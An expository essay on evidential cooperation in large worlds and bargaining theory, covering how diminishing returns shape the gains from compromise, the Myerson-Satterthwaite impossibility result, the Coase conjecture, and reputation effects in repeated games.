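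Doubts about how others make decisions can have the same effect. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that an agent's decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share its values. The ratio must then compare cooperators of the other type with cooperators of the agent's own type. Suppose both types are equally common, but each thinks cooperators are ten times as common among its own members. The ratio is then 1/10, and the compromise adds only 0.5% to what cooperators of an agent's own type would have produced for it anyway. This seems a more serious threat to ECL than a low overall share of cooperators, because a larger population does not reduce it.

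More types could make up for some of the loss. If there are $m$ types, and each expects $q$ agents of every other type for each agent of its own, the gain with square-root returns becomes $\sqrt{1+(m-1)q^2} - 1$. At a ratio of 1/9, the gain is 0.6% with two types and 49% with a hundred. Each of the other 99 types is rare, but everyone can give each one a first bit of help, which takes few resources. The population must still be large enough to contain many agents of every type.

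### How quickly returns diminish

The size of the loss also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein repeats the two-type example with logarithmic returns. Each agent has $r$ units of resources, and $x$ units spent on a type's aims produce $\log x$ of utility for it. The best compromise is for every agent to spend a share $p$ on its own type and $1-p$ on the other. The proportional gain is

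$$\frac{p\log(pr) + (1-p)\log((1-p)r)}{p\log r} - 1.$$

| Share of others thought to have one's own type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns, 100 units | Gain with logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 75% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a type gets nothing from an agent that spends only one unit on it. Trade therefore requires $(1-p)r > 1$. (The paper mistakenly prints the condition as $p \leq 1/r$.) With 100 units, each type must think that more than 1% of the other agents are of the opposite type, and with a billion units the threshold falls to one in a billion.

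With logarithmic returns, an agent that thinks the other type is rare still expects help from fewer agents, and each of them still gives less, but the smaller gifts are worth almost as much. If an agent has a billion units, giving the other type a tenth of them produces 89% of the utility that giving all of them would. As $r$ grows, the gain approaches $q$, which is 100%, 33% and 11% for the three rows of the table.

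Other returns can be compared in the same way. If $x$ units of resources produce $x^a$ of utility, where $a$ is between 0 and 1, the gain is

$$\bigl(1+q^{1/(1-a)}\bigr)^{1-a} - 1 \approx (1-a)\,q^{1/(1-a)},$$

where the approximation holds for small $q$. The exponent on $q$ is 2 for square roots, which gives the double decrease, and it approaches 1 as $a$ approaches 0. If returns are nearly linear, with $a = 0.9$, the exponent is 10. The gain is then 7% when both types expect equal numbers, but less than 0.001% when each thinks that 75% of the others are like itself. With exactly linear returns there is nothing to gain in any of these cases.

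Percentage gains in utility are hard to compare across different kinds of returns, because they depend on where each utility scale has its zero. Another measure of a compromise is how much more resources every agent would need to do equally well without it. When each type thinks 90% of the others are like itself, agents with square-root returns would need 1.2% more. With logarithmic returns, agents with 100 units would need 16% more, and agents with a billion would need about seven times what they have. So a gain of 9% in the last row of the table is worth far more than it looks.

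### Paretotopia

Treutlein's logarithmic example adapts an idea from Eric Drexler. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), Drexler argued that advanced AI could expand productive capacity so much that fighting over shares would no longer make sense. He called the region of outcomes in which all parties gain a great deal "Paretotopia".

Suppose two parties each hold half of the world's resources and have logarithmic utility. If total resources grow by 50% and one party takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had. If resources grow a thousandfold and one party takes 90%, the other still has 200 times as much as before.

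Larger growth also weakens the incentive to take more than an equal share. After growth of 50%, a party with 90% of the total gains almost two and a half times as much utility as it would from an equal division. After thousandfold growth, it gains only about 8.5% more than it would from an equal division. Drexler adds that a party that tries to take nearly everything risks a conflict. With thousandfold growth, an 8% chance of ending up back where it started would cancel the advantage of taking 90%. With 50% growth, that chance would have to be 59%.

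Drexler's parties know who they are dealing with, so his argument is about how to divide a surplus rather than whether a partner exists. In his argument, having some share matters much more than having a large one. Treutlein shows that the same kind of returns also protects a compromise against disagreement about which type is common.

Real preferences may not be logarithmic. A later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, points out that under logarithmic utility, doubling an income of $100,000 is worth as much as doubling one of $100 million. Most people would care far more about the first, so the logarithm may understate how quickly returns from personal consumption diminish. The article also grants that people who want power over others remain a problem however much wealth there is.

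Altruists, the people most likely to act on ECL, may have quite different returns. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible values the second billion as much as the first. In Treutlein's additive model, returns can diminish only within each universe, for example because each civilisation uses up the most efficient ways of helping a given type first. If efficient opportunities don't run out, returns are close to linear, and even moderate disagreement about which type is more common leaves almost nothing to gain.

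## What is lost when agents can misstate what they want?

Agents who can talk to each other can recover some of these losses by saying what they want and what they have. But an agent may do better by lying. Suppose a painting is worth 30 dollars to its owner and 60 to a buyer, and neither knows the other's value. The owner may get a higher price by claiming that she won't sell for less than 50, and the buyer may get a lower one by claiming that he won't pay more than 40. If both do this, they may give up, although any price between 30 and 60 would have suited them both.

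### Honest reports

A mechanism, as we saw earlier, turns the agents' reports of their types into an outcome. In a sale, the outcome is whether the object changes hands and who pays what. Economists usually look for mechanisms with three properties:

- Incentive compatibility. Each type does best by reporting honestly, provided the others do so too. If $U(r \mid t)$ is what an agent of type $t$ expects when it reports $r$, then $U(t \mid t) \geq U(r \mid t)$ for every $t$ and $r$.
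- Voluntary participation. An agent that knows its own type never expects to do worse than it would without a deal.
- Budget balance. The agents receive no more money in total than they pay in, so nobody outside has to subsidise them.

Real bargainers rarely report their values directly. They make offers, bluff and walk out. But *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains why it is enough to study honest reports. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, an assistant could ask each player in confidence for their value, work out what they would have done in the game, and carry out the result. If a player could gain by lying to the assistant, they could also have gained by playing the game differently, so the game would not have been in equilibrium. Economists call this the revelation principle. It implies that if no honest mechanism can achieve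 an outcome, no bargaining game can either.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. The object's value to the seller, $s$, and its value to the buyer, $b$, are independent random variables, each with positive density everywhere on its own interval. Each trader knows only their own value, and both are risk-neutral. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if the interiors of the two intervals overlap, no mechanism with the three properties above is ex post efficient, which would require transferring the object whenever $b > s$ and leaving it with the seller whenever $b < s$.

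Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) give a short proof in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*. It starts from the fact that honest reporting determines how much more one type gains than another. Compare a seller who values the object at 0.50 with one who values it at 0.51. If the first claims 0.51, she gets the same chance of a sale and the same expected payment as the second, but the object she gives up is worth 0.01 less to her. To keep her honest, the mechanism must give her an expected gain that exceeds the second seller's by at least 0.01 times the second seller's chance of a sale. Keeping the second seller from claiming 0.50 sets an upper limit in the same way, and the two limits converge as the difference in value shrinks. The rule for when the object changes hands therefore determines every type's expected gain, apart from a constant that is the same for all types of that trader.

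A Groves mechanism gives traders no reason to lie and produces efficient trade. If the buyer reports a higher value than the seller, the buyer pays the seller's reported value and the seller receives the buyer's. A trader's own report doesn't affect the price that trader faces, only whether the sale happens, and an honest report makes it happen exactly when the trader benefits. Each trader gets the whole gain, $b - s$. But the buyer pays only $s$ while the seller receives $b$, so an outsider has to add $b - s$ to every sale.

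By the first step, any other honest and efficient mechanism gives each type the same expected gain as this one, minus a fixed fee for each trader. The remaining task is to show that the fees can't cover the deficit. A fee can't exceed what the trader's worst-off type would gain, or that type would stay out. The worst-off seller is the one with the highest possible value, $\bar{s}$, and the worst-off buyer is the one with the lowest, $\underline{b}$. The theorem therefore holds if

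$$E[\max(b-\bar{s},0)] + E[\max(\underline{b}-s,0)] < E[\max(b-s,0)],$$

where the left side is the most that the fees can raise and the right side is the expected deficit.

If $b$ is above $\bar{s}$ and $s$ is below $\underline{b}$, the two terms on the left add up to $(b-s) - (\bar{s}-\underline{b})$, which is less than $b-s$ because the intervals overlap. Otherwise, at most one term is positive, and it is no larger than the gain on the right. If both values lie inside the overlap, both terms are zero even when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. So the fees fall short on average.

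An efficient mechanism can need a subsidy even when the ranges of $s$ and $b$ overlap only slightly. Let $s$ be uniform between 0 and 1 and $b$ uniform between 0.8 and 1.8. A sale would then benefit both traders in 98% of cases, but an efficient mechanism would need a subsidy of 0.16, a fifth of the average gain of 0.80. With no subsidy, the traders would still get 91% of that gain if they could only accept or refuse a fixed price of 0.9.

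### The uniform example

In the standard example, both values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the average gain from efficient trade is 1/6. A seller with value 1 or a buyer with value 0 can never gain from a sale, so the mechanism cannot charge any fees, and the subsidy would have to be the whole 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the best the traders can do without a subsidy. They showed that in any equilibrium of any game the traders are free to decline, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average when they trade. If they traded whenever $b > s$, this average would be only 1/3. Dropping the trades with the smallest gains raises the average while sacrificing the least total gain. If they trade only when the difference is at least $k$, the average is $(1+2k)/3$, which reaches 1/2 at $k = 1/4$.

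So under the best mechanism, the object changes hands only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A positive difference of $x$ has density $1-x$, so the share of the possible gains that survives is

$$\frac{\int_{1/4}^1 x(1-x)\,dx}{\int_0^1 x(1-x)\,dx} = \frac{9/64}{1/6} = \frac{27}{32} \approx 84\%.$$

The traders can achieve this with a simple game, which Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. Buyer and seller submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at a price halfway between the two offers. In one equilibrium, the seller offers $\tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{4}$ and the buyer offers $\tfrac{2}{3}b + \tfrac{1}{12}$.

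The seller's offers are uniform between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises his offer $y$ slightly, he wins a few extra sales, each worth $b - y$ to him, but he also pays half of the increase in every sale he would have made anyway, which is why he shades his offer. The two effects balance when $b - y = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - \tfrac{1}{4})$, which gives $y = \tfrac{2}{3}b + \tfrac{1}{12}$.

If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.6, they offer 0.45 and about 0.48, and they trade. If the buyer's value is only 0.5, he offers about 0.42, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 0.2. The table compares this equilibrium with other ways of trading.

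| Procedure | They trade when | How often they trade | Share of the possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | $b > s$ | 50% | 100% |
| Best mechanism without a subsidy | $b - s \geq 1/4$ | 28% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | $s \leq 1/2 \leq b$ | 25% | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | $b - s \geq 1/2$ | 12.5% | 50%, half of it for the broker |

A fixed price does surprisingly well even though it takes little account of what the traders know. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that it loses at most half of the possible gains from trade if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

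The best mechanism also requires traders to give up some sales that would benefit them both. Ausubel and colleagues point out that in 7 cases out of 32, the sealed offers reveal such a sale but the rules forbid it. If the traders expected to ignore the rules and keep bargaining in those cases, they would make different sealed offers.

### What the theorem depends on

Misstatement causes a loss only if the traders are unsure whether there is any gain from trade. If the lowest possible buyer's value is at least as high as the highest possible seller's value, they can always trade at a fixed price in between, without reporting their values. A fixed price also works if they know each other's values but not how much the other minds delay.

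The impossibility result also requires the traders' possible values to fill whole intervals. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probabilities. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing is then efficient, because they should trade only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3. But if every value in between has even a small probability density, efficiency is again impossible.

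Independence matters because, when values are correlated, one trader's report is evidence about the other's value. The mechanism can use this evidence to check reports, and can reward or penalise the traders according to how consistent their reports are. Ausubel and colleagues cite two papers showing that efficient trade may be possible in this case.

In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) replace the requirement that utility be linear in money with the assumption that the object is a normal good, meaning roughly that people will pay more for it when they are richer. They find that efficient trade is possible if private information does not affect the traders' utilities too strongly, and in some natural examples even if it does.

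Voluntary participation is essential too. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed efficient mechanisms that induce honest reports and need no subsidy, but some types expect to lose by taking part. Traders who sign up before they know their values might accept such a mechanism, which is another advantage of deals made ex ante.

Who owns what also matters. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer studied partners who each own a share of an asset and want to give it all to whoever values it most. With two partners and uniformly distributed values, an efficient mechanism exists as long as neither owns more than about 79%. A seller always wants to overstate her value and a buyer to understate his, but a partner who may end up buying or selling has less reason to do either.

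The loss can be greater when the seller's private information also affects the buyer's value. Suppose a used car is worth $s$ to its seller, who alone knows its condition, and $1.5s$ to any buyer, with $s$ uniform between 0 and 1. At a price $p$, only sellers with $s$ below $p$ accept, so the average car on offer is worth $p/2$ to its seller and $0.75p$ to the buyer, who therefore loses on average at every price. Although every car is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, no mechanism with the three properties can produce any trade unless buyers value cars at least twice as much as sellers do.

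The loss shrinks quickly as the market grows. Ausubel and colleagues report a result by Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams about markets with $m$ buyers and $m$ sellers, in which the price equates the supply and demand that the traders reveal. Traders misstate their values by an amount of order $1/m$, so the only trades that fail are those with gains of order $1/m$ or less. These trades are only about a fraction $1/m$ of the total, so the inefficiency is of order $1/m^2$ and falls about a hundredfold when the number of traders rises tenfold.

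### How much do real bargainers lose?

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) compares actual negotiations with the theoretical limit. It uses data on about 265,000 bargaining sequences at wholesale used-car auctions, where dealers buy from other dealers, rental companies, banks and manufacturers. Each seller sets a secret reserve price. If the highest bid is below it, the seller and the highest bidder negotiate by alternating offers.

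Larsen estimated the distribution of buyers' values from the auction bids and bounded sellers' values using their responses to the first offer, which is the auction price. Given these distributions, the best mechanism would lose about 9 to 59 dollars per negotiation compared with full information. Actual bargaining fell short of the best mechanism by 377 to 1,123 dollars for cars sold by dealers and 223 to 834 dollars for cars sold by large institutions. Altogether, the traders lost 12–23% of the possible gains. About 35% of negotiations failed, and in over half of those the buyer valued the car more than the seller did.

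So the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found explains very little of the loss in this market. Larsen suggests that the traders may be in a bad equilibrium, that alternating offers may be an inefficient procedure, or that the best mechanism is too complicated for real traders because it relies on common knowledge of how everyone's values are distributed.

Bargainers can fail to agree even when they know each other's preferences. *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) tested this with an experiment that Roth (1986) describes in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1% chance of a prize. The prize was 20 dollars for one player and 5 dollars for the other, and if they did not agree in time, both got nothing. Each player wants as many tickets as possible, so in Nash's terms they have complete information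 even if neither knows the other's prize. Nash's solution gives each player 50 tickets.

The experiment had eight conditions. Both players knew both prizes, only one did, or neither did, and in half of the conditions it was common knowledge who knew what. When the player with the smaller prize did not know the other's prize, agreements clustered around 50 tickets each. When that player did know it, a second cluster appeared around 20 tickets for the player with the larger prize and 80 for the other, which gives each an expected 4 dollars.

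Disagreement was most frequent, at 33%, when only the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes and did not know that the other player lacked this information. In this case, a player who asked for 80 tickets, citing a small prize, met with disbelief and could not tell whether it was honest or a tactic. Players with the smaller prize who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached an agreement, but the extra disagreements cancelled the benefit.

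Some players benefited from keeping their prize secret. Crawford (2013) notes in the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* that when everyone knew that only the player with the larger prize had seen both prizes, that player usually refused to reveal their own. Many of the others suspected that the deal was unfair, but most settled for 50 tickets. Crawford thinks players coordinate using shared ideas of fairness, choosing among those that their common information lets them apply. Agents in ECL would have to do the same without exchanging proposals, and these players often failed to agree even though only two standards of fairness seemed relevant.

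### Telling only those who have committed themselves

Players like these could do better if they could prove what they say. Sometimes the ability to prove it is enough to bring out the truth. If sellers can show buyers an inspection report, those with the best cars will do so. Buyers then assume the remaining cars are worse, so the owners of the next best cars show their reports too, and so on until nearly everyone has. But an agent may hold back if the proof also reveals something others could exploit.

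*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with an example of war. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Suppose, for example, that the territory is worth 1 and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If country 2 is strong, it wins with probability 0.6 and will accept no less than a share of 0.5. If it is weak, it wins with probability 0.2 and will accept 0.1. Country 1 thinks country 2 is strong with probability 1/4. Offering 0.1 gives country 1 an expected payoff of 0.75, even with the risk of war, while offering 0.5, which either type would accept, gives it only 0.5. So country 1 offers 0.1, and the two countries fight if country 2 is strong.

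If country 2 is strong, it could prove this by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also learn the location of a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. Country 2 therefore keeps them out, and the war goes ahead.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give the players devices that can make both actions and disclosure depend on the other players' devices. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 to leave the weak point alone and to offer, say, 0.6 to a strong country. Each side then gains 0.1 compared with war. More generally, each device discloses its owner's type and plays its part in the agreement if all the others are the agreed devices. If one player has submitted a different device, the others punish that player and don't disclose their types to it.

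Françoise Forges had found that similar devices without disclosure can support only incentive-compatible outcomes. Verified disclosure removes this condition, because players can't lie and the others punish anyone who refuses to disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the devices can then support any feasible outcome in which each type expects at least as much as it could get while the others punish it. In the uniform example, the traders could reveal their values, trade at the midpoint whenever $b > s$, and obtain all the possible gains.

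A device that requires an exact match would reject a partner whose device behaves identically but is written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe programs that check what the other programs would do. Programs could go on simulating each other forever, so each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and a shared random signal makes them do this at the same time. A player can gain at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{-2} - 1$ times the largest payoff in the game by exploiting this, which is about 2% if $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

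This makes efficiency possible only if agents can prove their types, verify each other's commitments and settle on the same outcome. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 were transparent enough for this. Sharing a program may also reveal the private information it was supposed to protect. As one solution, they suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box that releases only the agreed information.

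Agents in different parts of the universe can't inspect each other this way. They could at most simulate each other, and Treutlein thinks deals based on mutual simulation are probably feasible only for superhuman AI.

### Agents who report nothing

Treutlein's feasible set for ECL contains every combination of expected utilities that the types' actions can produce. A compromise must benefit each type, but Treutlein does not require it to be incentive compatible.

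This seems reasonable because agents who exchange no messages don't need an incentive to report honestly. A civilisation can't get more help from distant agents by claiming to be poorer or needier than it is, so nobody has to give up good trades to keep the others honest.

However, an agent of one type can still act as if it were another type. This is tempting when the types differ in resources. If the compromise requires every agent to give away half of its resources, a rich civilisation can give only what a poor one would and keep the rest, and nobody will ever find out. There is no such temptation when the types differ only in their values, because an agent that acts on another type's values just helps that type more.

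Suppose half of a large population has one set of values and half has another, and utility is the square root of the resources spent. Under a compromise between the two types, a civilisation with 10 units should spend 5 on the other type's values. If it acts as though it had only 5 units, it spends 2.5 on them and 7.5 on its own. Its own type gains 0.50 in utility, but loses 0.65 if a rich civilisation of the other type does the same. Whether understating benefits its type overall depends on how far the civilisation regards its choice as evidence about what others will do. It does if, for every 100 rich civilisations of its own type that would do the same, fewer than 77 of the other type would. Keeping all 10 units is better than the compromise only if that number is below 41. Between 41 and 77, a civilisation has a reason to understate its resources but not to abandon the compromise.

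Less demanding terms can remove this temptation. If agents expect 50 agents of the other type to choose as they do for every 100 of their own type, and the compromise requires only a fifth of everyone's resources, no agent gains by giving less. Adjusting beliefs for the share of cooperators, as Treutlein does, would lead to the same terms. So incentive compatibility adds no further restriction here, as long as the terms already reflect how strongly the agents' choices are linked.

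An agent may regard joining the compromise and estimating its own resources as separate decisions. It may believe that distant agents will join if it does, but not that their estimates of what they can spare are linked to its own. Agents who think this way would all join and then contribute less than they should, so Treutlein's feasible set would overstate what they can achieve.

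## What do repeated dealings reveal about the other party?

Under the best mechanism for the uniform example, traders sometimes have to abandon a sale even though their offers show that both would benefit. Most bargainers would instead make another offer, using what earlier refusals revealed about the other party. Having to back up its claims by waiting limits how much an agent can lie, but waiting also reduces the gains from trade.

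### Haggling over a known surplus

With complete information, there is nothing to learn and no reason to wait, so in Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, the two players agree at once on how to split the pie. To find their shares, let $\delta$ be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that the pie keeps from one round to the next, and let $x$ be the share that a proposer gets. A player who refuses an offer becomes the proposer one round later, which is worth $\delta x$ now. The proposer therefore offers exactly $\delta x$ and keeps the rest, so $x = 1 - \delta x$ and

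$$x = \frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53% and the other player 47%. The advantage of going first disappears as the rounds get shorter. If one player is twice as impatient as the other, the more impatient player's share approaches one third.

### How doubt causes delay

Suppose a seller has an object that is worth nothing to her. It is worth 3 or 1 to the buyer, with equal probability, and only he knows which. She can name a price in each of two periods, and the discount factor is one half.

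The seller asks for 2 and then, if the buyer refuses, for 1. A high-value buyer gains 3 − 2 = 1 by accepting at once. Waiting would gain him 3 − 1 = 2 one period later, which is also worth 1 now, so he is indifferent and buys. A low-value buyer waits. The seller expects ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ × 1 = 1.25.

None of her other plans is better:

- If she asks for 1 at once, both types accept and she gets 1.
- If she starts between 1 and 2, the high-value buyer still accepts, but he pays less.
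- If she starts above 2, the high-value buyer can't always accept. If he did, a refusal would show that the buyer had a low value, the price would fall to 1, and he would do better to wait. He must refuse half the time, which leaves her just willing to ask for 3 again. She gets at most ¼ × 3 + ½ × ¾ = 1.125.
- If she starts above 3, nobody buys in the first period, and she gets 0.75 by asking for 3 in the second.

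The total surplus is ½ × 3 + ½ × ½ × 1 = 1.75, compared with 2 if trade were immediate. The other 0.25 is lost because the low-value buyer waits, which is the only way he can prove that he won't pay 2.

The seller would do better if she could commit to a price of 3 and never lower it. She would then expect 1.5. But once a buyer has refused 3, she would want to lower the price, and the buyer knows this.

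### The Coase conjecture

This weakness gets worse when the seller can change the price more often. By the formulas of Ausubel and colleagues, the example has the same solution without a last period, and the seller asks for $3 - 2\delta$ and then for 1 at any discount factor $\delta$.

| Discount factor | First price | Seller's expected revenue | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
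| 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.005 | 1.995 |

Short rounds remove nearly all the delay and nearly all the seller's power. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist who sells a durable good and can change its price often must sell at close to the lowest price from the start. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, although they have since proved versions of it.

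The seller gains little from being confident that the buyer's value is high. Suppose she is 99% sure that it is 3. Bargaining then takes at most 12 rounds, however short the rounds are. With one offer a day and an interest rate of 10% a year, a high-value buyer loses almost nothing by waiting 11 days for a price of 1, so the seller's first price can be only about 1.01. If she could commit to a price of 3, she would expect to receive 2.97.

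These results rely on a guaranteed gain from trade, which exists because even the low-value buyer values the object at 1 more than the seller does. Eventually, separating the remaining buyers is no longer profitable for the seller, so she sells to all of them at a price equal to the lowest buyer's value. We can work backwards from that final sale to a single solution.

If the buyer's value can be arbitrarily close to the seller's, no round is certain to be the last, and there are many equilibria. Suppose the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the seller's is 0. The Coase conjecture still holds in equilibria where each type of buyer will accept any price up to a fixed limit, whatever happened earlier. In the simplest of these, with 10% interest, the first price is 0.042 if the seller makes weekly offers and 0.016 if she makes daily ones. But in other equilibria she starts at 0.5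 and lowers the price very slowly. If she ever cut it faster, the buyer would expect the low prices of the first kind of equilibrium and she would lose almost all her profit, so she keeps to the slow cuts and gets nearly as much as if she could commit to 0.5.

So a small chance that the buyer has almost nothing to gain can restore the seller's power. Ausubel and colleagues think economists should not assume such equilibria away, because this kind of reputation is one of the main reasons to study repeated dealings.

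The outcome also depends on who makes the offers. If the buyer makes all of them, he offers the seller's cost and she accepts at once. If they alternate, the buyer usually makes no serious offer, so his turns only add delay. An offer that only a high-value buyer would make reveals his value, and the seller can then hold out for about half of it, so he does better to wait for her next price.

### Delay that short rounds don't remove

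When the seller's private information also affects what the good is worth to the buyer, delay can persist even if offers are almost continuous. Suppose half of all used cars are bad, worth nothing to their sellers and $2,000 to buyers. The other half are good, worth $4,000 to their sellers and $5,000 to buyers. The average car is worth $3,500 to a buyer, which is less than the owner of a good car will accept.

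Ausubel and colleagues describe a model by Raymond Deneckere and Meng-Yu Liang in which the buyer makes all the offers. As the rounds get shorter, half of the bad cars sell immediately for 1. All the other cars sell for 4, but only after a delay that cuts the value of that price to a quarter, which takes about 14 years at 10% interest. A shorter delay would tempt every owner of a bad car to wait for the higher price.

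Strikes provide some evidence on these theories. A strike can show a union that the firm can't pay more. In a documentary about the 1984 talks at General Motors Canada, a union leader says that after a month he might believe the company had made its last offer, but not after five days. Strikes occur in 10–20% of contract negotiations, and in the United States they last about 40 days on average. If the two sides can make offers every day, the basic model may predict shorter strikes than this. It also predicts that wages fall as a strike goes on. One study found a fall of 3% per 100 days, but another found no significant relationship.

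### Doubt on both sides

In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information: An Infinite-Horizon Model with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, Cramton (1984) let both traders have private values and had the seller make every offer. A seller with a low value is impatient because she expects a large gain, so she names a price that reveals her value. A seller with a high value asks for a price that nobody will pay, and by waiting she shows that her value is high.

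In Cramton's example, the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1, the buyer's is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, and each round of waiting reduces the remaining gains by a quarter. Sellers with values below 0.52 reveal them in the first round, those between 0.52 and 0.67 in the second, those between 0.67 and 0.80 in the third, and the rest by the fifth.

In Cramton's model, every sale that would benefit both traders eventually takes place. But when both traders' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, delay destroys at least 32% of the possible gains, twice the 16% that traders lose under the best mechanism. That mechanism requires traders to commit to giving up the least valuable sales, which Cramton's traders can't do.

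Theory does not determine how much traders will actually lose. Lawrence Ausubel and Deneckere later showed that if both values have the same range, trade almost disappears in Cramton's equilibrium as the rounds get shorter. Under the Coase conjecture, the lowest-value seller gets almost nothing, so she would imitate sellers with higher values unless they waited an extremely long time. But other equilibria of the same game come arbitrarily close to the 84% that the best mechanism achieves.

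Marcin Pęski's *Bargaining with Mechanisms* avoids this multiplicity by letting the parties propose procedures as well as prices. A party might offer a menu to choose from, arbitration, or "you divide and I choose". Multiple equilibria usually survive because each party fears that the other will draw a damaging conclusion from an unexpected offer. With a rich enough set of procedures, a party can design an offer that benefits each of its own types and that the other party will accept, whatever either party infers from it.

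Pęski proves that if both sides are patient and each has two possible types, each side's expected payoff before it learns its type is the same in every equilibrium. The outcome is always interim efficient but not always ex post efficient, so the object sometimes goes to the party that values it less. Pęski leaves open whether the method works with more than two types.

### A small chance of a cooperator

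Besides being unsure of each other's values, the parties may not know whether the other will cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, uncertainty about cooperation can help them.

Suppose Alice and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times and see each other's past moves. In each round they get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other loses 1. In the last round, both defect because nothing follows. In the round before that, cooperating can't change what happens next, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. In experiments, though, people often cooperate for a while and earn more than they would if both always defected.

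Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explained this by supposing that Alice thinks there is a small probability $\theta$ that Bob can play only tit for tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

If Bob is not a tit for tat player, he has a reason to pretend to be one. If he defects when tit for tat would cooperate, he reveals that he was pretending and both defect from then on, so he gains at most 1.5. If he keeps pretending, Alice has a reason to cooperate. With $n$ rounds left, she can cooperate until he defects and then always defect. She gets $n$ if he is a tit for tat player and loses at most 1 otherwise, so she expects at least $\theta n - 1$. If Bob plays tit for tat, his payoff is within 2.5 of hers. When $n$ is large, this is far more than the 1.5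 he could gain by defecting.

With these payoffs and $\theta$ = 10%, Bob is certain to play tit for tat while more than 72 rounds remain. The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. If we also exclude equilibria that another equilibrium would improve on, nobody defects while more than 73 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they cooperate for at least the first 927, or the first 297 if $\theta$ is only 1%. These bounds are cautious, and cooperation may last much longer. In the last round, Alice always defects, and so does Bob unless he really is a tit-for-tat player.

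Alice may even know that Bob is pretending. As long as Bob is not sure that she knows, he has a reason to continue, and she has a reason to play along. A lack of common knowledge makes cooperation possible here, whereas it prevented cooperation in the email game. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a slight lack of common knowledge about the number of rounds can also be enough to make cooperation possible.

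The result depends on what kind of cooperator Bob might be. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who might enjoy mutual cooperation. Doubt about whether one player is of this type is not enough to sustain cooperation. If each player is unsure about the other, they can cooperate until near the end, but constant defection is also an equilibrium. The possibility that Bob plays tit-for-tat supports cooperation more strongly because a tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and returns to it whenever Alice does.

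In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory in an experiment and concluded that it predicts behaviour well.

### A small chance of a stubborn bargainer

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, applied the same idea to dividing a pie. Each player has a small probability $z$ of being stubborn. A stubborn player always demands a fixed share and refuses anything less. If the only stubborn types demand 60%, everyone else imitates them, so each player demands 60% and waits for the other to give in.

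A player who suggests a compromise reveals that they are not stubborn, which makes compromising less attractive than it seems. The other player may still be stubborn or can keep pretending to be, so by the logic of the Coase conjecture, the player who suggested the compromise soon concedes. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, compares revealing oneself to admitting defeat.

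Suppose the pie loses 1% of its value with each day of delay. A player who concedes now gets 0.4, so waiting another day loses 0.004. If the other player concedes during that day, the player who waited gets 0.6, which is 0.2 more. Waiting and conceding are equally good if the other player has a 2% chance per day of conceding, since 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004. In equilibrium both players concede at this rate, and the first concession comes after about 25 days on average. If $z$ is 1%, any player who has not conceded after 230 days is certainly stubborn.

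Conceding at once is as good as any other plan, so an ordinary player expects only 0.4 of the pie. Together, the two players lose at least a fifth of it, even though the chance that both are stubborn and never agree is only one in ten thousand. Reducing $z$ does not reduce this loss, because the players concede at the same rate and pretend to be stubborn for longer.

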